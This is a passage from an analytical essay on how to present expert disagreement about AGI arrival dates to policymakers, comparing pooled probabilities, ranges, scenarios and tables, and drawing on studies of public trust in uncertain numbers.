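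Late arrival is also a risk worth planning for. A government that trains surgeons for careers lasting past 2060 needs to know the chance that AGI will not have arrived by then. That chance is about 1% under the invented panel's median and 23% under the pool. Leaving out disagreement makes both tails look thinner than they are, so a government may prepare too little for AGI and also abandon too soon the things it will need if AGI is late.

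### One forecast or several

Some specialists in expert judgment would object to giving a minister the 22% at all. David Keith, who works on climate and energy, argued in 1996 that analysts should show experts separately when they hold rival models, and the policy analyst Granger Morgan argued similarly in 2014. The economist Charles Manski has warned about the false certainty of forecasts that hide such differences.

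A pooled probability of AGI by 2030 leaves out the reasons behind the individual forecasts, and those reasons affect what a government should do. If automated AI research will lead quickly to AI that is good at everything, a government should watch what happens inside a few AI companies. If companies will need new data for each field, it should watch hospitals, law firms and factories.

It can also hide the value of waiting. Suppose two panels each give a pooled 20% chance that AGI will arrive by 2030. On the first, every forecaster says 20%. On the second, one forecaster in five is certain that it will arrive by then and the others are certain that it won't. With the same costs as before, acting now gains £5 million on average for either panel (20% of £100 million, less £15 million). Suppose also that a year of new evidence would show which forecasters on the second panel were right, and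 that the precaution would still work if taken then. By waiting, the government would pay only in the one case in five where the precaution was needed, for an average gain of £17 million (20% × £85 million). If the first panel's forecasters don't expect to learn much within a year, waiting offers no such advantage.

This example overstates the case for waiting. Evidence about AI rarely settles anything within a year, and the AI Digest survey found that people with short and long timelines were about equally good at forecasting benchmarks. Governments can't wait for the argument to end before they start on precautions that take years to prepare. Still, a government should want to know whether the uncertainty comes from a dispute that evidence might settle, and the 20% alone doesn't show that.

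The main reply is that governments have to combine the forecasts sooner or later. A government that takes a precaution with a 15% threshold is acting as though the chance were above 15%, even if nobody wrote a number down. If it receives five curves without a summary, it will probably combine them badly, for instance by relying on whichever expert spoke to it last. Separate curves also let ministers who have already made up their minds about the precaution quote whichever forecaster supports them, whether that is the one who said 69% or the one who said 2%. Adamczewski's case for merging tasks and jobs rests partly on the same worry.

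Merging forecasts moves the selection to the analyst, who chooses the method. Depending on that choice, the same five forecasts can give a probability for 2030 anywhere from 5% to 22%, and few readers will notice. Analysts can limit this by fixing the method before they see the forecasts and keeping it the same between rounds.

It seems best to publish both, since that adds only one line. Most people who cite a survey keep one figure, so the order matters. The pooled chance by a stated date is the better one to put first, because a reader who sees nothing else can at least compare it with a threshold. Where the experts may have answered different questions, as with HLMI and FAOL, two figures have to come first.

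Showing rival models separately is also hard because surveys seldom record which model an expert holds. Grace and colleagues asked ESPAI respondents for dates but not for their reasons, so they could at most plot individual curves. Sorting people by profession is easy but would miss most of the disagreement, since the professions in LEAP gave very similar forecasts on average. LEAP's written explanations are a better starting point, because its researchers could sort them by the argument each expert relied on and give a pooled curve for each argument.

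### How readers react to a range

Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that readers will trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) used four online experiments with 4,249 people and one experiment on the BBC News website to test whether this happens.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global temperatures. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third group saw the number with a warning that it was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 when it appeared alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the warning. The drop for the range was small enough to be due to chance.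 Trust in the people who wrote the report was the same with the range and fell slightly with the warning.

Across the four online experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the number by about 0.15 standard deviations, and a verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. Prior attitudes had little effect on these reactions. In an experiment on migration statistics, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but reacted to the range as everyone else did. On the BBC website, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real story about unemployment. Those who read that the rate was "between 3.7% and 4.1%" considered it less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but trusted it just as much.

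In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, and this hardly changed how uncertain readers thought the number was. They suggest that people couldn't tell a wide range from a narrow one without something to compare it with. If the same is true of AI forecasts, widening a published range from 2039–2065 to 2036–2073 may not make readers see the forecast as more uncertain, however sound the statistics. Whoever publishes the range would need to explain in words that the experts disagree and by how much.

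The third experiment compared several ways of writing the same uncertainty about a fall in unemployment. A central figure followed by a range, "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)", didn't significantly reduce trust, although the top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom. The range alone did reduce trust, and the word "estimated" gave readers no sense of uncertainty. This is one experiment on one statistic, so it is only a mild reason to keep a central date beside a range of dates for transformative AI.

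A range might affect trust in forecasts differently from trust in statistics about the present, because people know that the future is uncertain. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, first repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that 17% of people in their seventies with COVID-19 need hospital care, with or without a range of 10% to 34%. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the number and did not affect trust in its source. In a second study, 2,309 people in the UK saw either current or projected deaths from COVID-19, and a range again did little harm to trust for either. Vague warnings about uncertainty reduced trust in both the numbers and the people who produced them.

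Not all the evidence agrees. Kerr and colleagues cite another COVID-19 study, in which people who saw a range for future deaths reported less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older research in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite. It also mentions research in which people's prior beliefs about climate change or gun laws affected which part of a range they considered most likely. A reader who thinks AI is overhyped could similarly see "2031 to 2058" and consider the dates near 2058 most likely.

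These experiments tested how people respond to a range around one source's figure, not to being told that experts contradict one another. A range can look like candour, but a dispute can make some of the experts look incompetent and give opponents of a policy an excuse for doing nothing. The participants were also members of the public, while the people who set AI policy have advisers and can ask questions. The Forecasting Research Institute could cheaply test how people respond to reported disagreement, since LEAP already surveys the public. It could show one group a single AGI date, another a range, and a third the same range with a sentence on how far apart the experts are, then ask each group whether it trusts the forecast and what it would do.

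### How governments present the disagreement

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent official account. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit commissioned it, and more than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report came out in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025.

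It uses four scenarios for the years to 2030 from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. In the first, progress stalls and AI remains unreliable at tasks that take people hours. In the second, progress slows and AI becomes a useful assistant. In the third, progress continues at its recent pace, and AI completes many digital tasks that would take a professional a month. In the fourth, progress accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. Each scenario has a historical parallel. For example, the speed of passenger aircraft stopped rising around 1960, while the cost and speed of DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially for two decades.

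Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and give no probabilities for them. This helps readers see at once that experts disagree, and each scenario comes with an explanation of how it could happen, which a pooled curve can't provide. Leaving out the numbers probably also makes it easier for so many contributors to sign the same text.

"Plausible" can describe very different probabilities, however. The fourth scenario is close to LEAP's definition of AGI, for which the median expert's dates imply a chance of about 2% by 2030. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of something at least as demanding before 2028. Both forecasters could call the scenario plausible, but a government that acts only when the probability exceeds 15% would act on the second forecast and not the first. Without probabilities, the list of scenarios also can't show the effect of new evidence, such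 as METR's measurements and the Navier–Stokes proof, which made a stall less likely in 2026.

When Bengio and colleagues give forecasts, they mostly report the central estimate. For the FrontierMath benchmark, they give only the median expert's forecast, that AI would score 75% by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the source of that forecast, also reports the spread. A minister shown the spread would have learned that almost a quarter of the panel expected AI to score at least 90% by 2030, a score it passed in 2026.

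They also write that experts expect "limited" deployment of self-driving vehicles in 2030. That word is defensible for the 20% of US ride-hailing trips that LEAP's median expert expected, but it doesn't convey the pooled range of 7–46%.

A report can show policymakers in a single sentence how expert groups disagree. Bengio and colleagues do so when they report that AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20% that AI progress would soon squeeze six years of advances into two, while superforecasters gave 8%. A reader can see that the groups differ, and that neither considers such a speed-up likely or negligible.

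National governments pass this material on in shorter form. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) introduces the findings to Australian readers on its page *International AI safety report 2026*, which presents the outlook to 2030 as a set of possible paths, starting with a slowdown or a plateau. Someone who reads only that page learns that the future of AI is uncertain but gets no help deciding what to do about it.

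Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to harm. They recommend contingency planning across several scenarios. That is good advice for choosing which plans to write, but a government that can't afford them all needs to know roughly how likely each scenario is before it can decide which plans to fund first.

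### Formats compared

The table shows what different formats would give a reader for the five invented forecasters.

| Format | What the reader sees | What the reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Median year | 2040 | How unsure or divided the forecasters are |
| Typical forecaster's range | 2035–2045 | That the forecasters' central dates are up to 51 years apart |
| Pooled range | 2031–2058 | How much of the width is disagreement, and the chance by 2030 |
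| Scenarios | Arrival by 2030 and arrival after 2060 are both plausible | How likely either one is |
| Chance by a date, with its spread | 22% by 2030; the forecasters' own figures run from 2% to 69% | When AGI is likely if it doesn't arrive by 2030 |

Adamczewski's recommended text for ESPAI gives the years in which the merged curve for tasks and jobs reaches 20% and 80%, which are 2048 and 2103, along with the range covering the middle half of experts' probabilities for each year, such as 1% to 60% for 2048. This is much better than a single year. Adamczewski concedes that it simplifies, since no respondent was asked about 2048 or 2103. It also relies on the doubtful merger of tasks and jobs, and it covers only the years when the curve crosses 20% and 80%, so a government planning for 2035 would still have to guess the probability for that year.

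For readers with less patience, Adamczewski offers a version with only the first part, which calls automation "unlikely (20%)" by 2048 and says that it "probably will (80%)" be feasible by 2103. Putting a number beside each word is sensible because people differ widely in what they take "unlikely" to mean. The shortest version says that full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. It omits the disagreement and the 20% chance of an earlier date, which are most of what a cautious government would want to know. If there is room for only one sentence, the probability that full automation will be feasible by a near date would be more useful.

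A table from 80,000 Hours gives the year by which each of five groups sees a 25% chance of AGI, along with each group's strengths and weaknesses. The years range from 2026 for the leaders of AI companies to 2047 for the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. The 25% threshold draws attention to early arrival, and separate rows let readers discount a group they distrust. But the rows use different definitions and come from different years, and each hides the disagreement within its group. Tables like this also go out of date unevenly. The Metaculus row gives a January 2025 forecast of 2027, while the text above the table gives a February 2026 forecast of 2029.

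An older table by Epoch AI lists, for each published forecast, the probability of transformative AI by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the years by which that probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. One forecast, based on the amount of computing that nature needed to produce intelligence, has probabilities of 8%, 47% and 78%, and its years are 2031, 2052 and some year after 2100. Someone with a deadline can use the probabilities, and someone who only wants a date can use the years. The table lists the forecasts separately, so readers can see where they differ but have to do any averaging themselves.

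ESPAI's fixed-years answers can be summarized for a government with a deadline without fitting any curves: "In 2023, AI researchers gave an average chance of 18% that machines able to do every task would be feasible within ten years. The typical researcher said 10%, and about one in seven said 50% or more." This statement includes the event and the survey date, gives a figure to compare with a threshold, and shows how divided opinion is. It would still need a note that researchers who answered the other form of the question expected such machines sooner.
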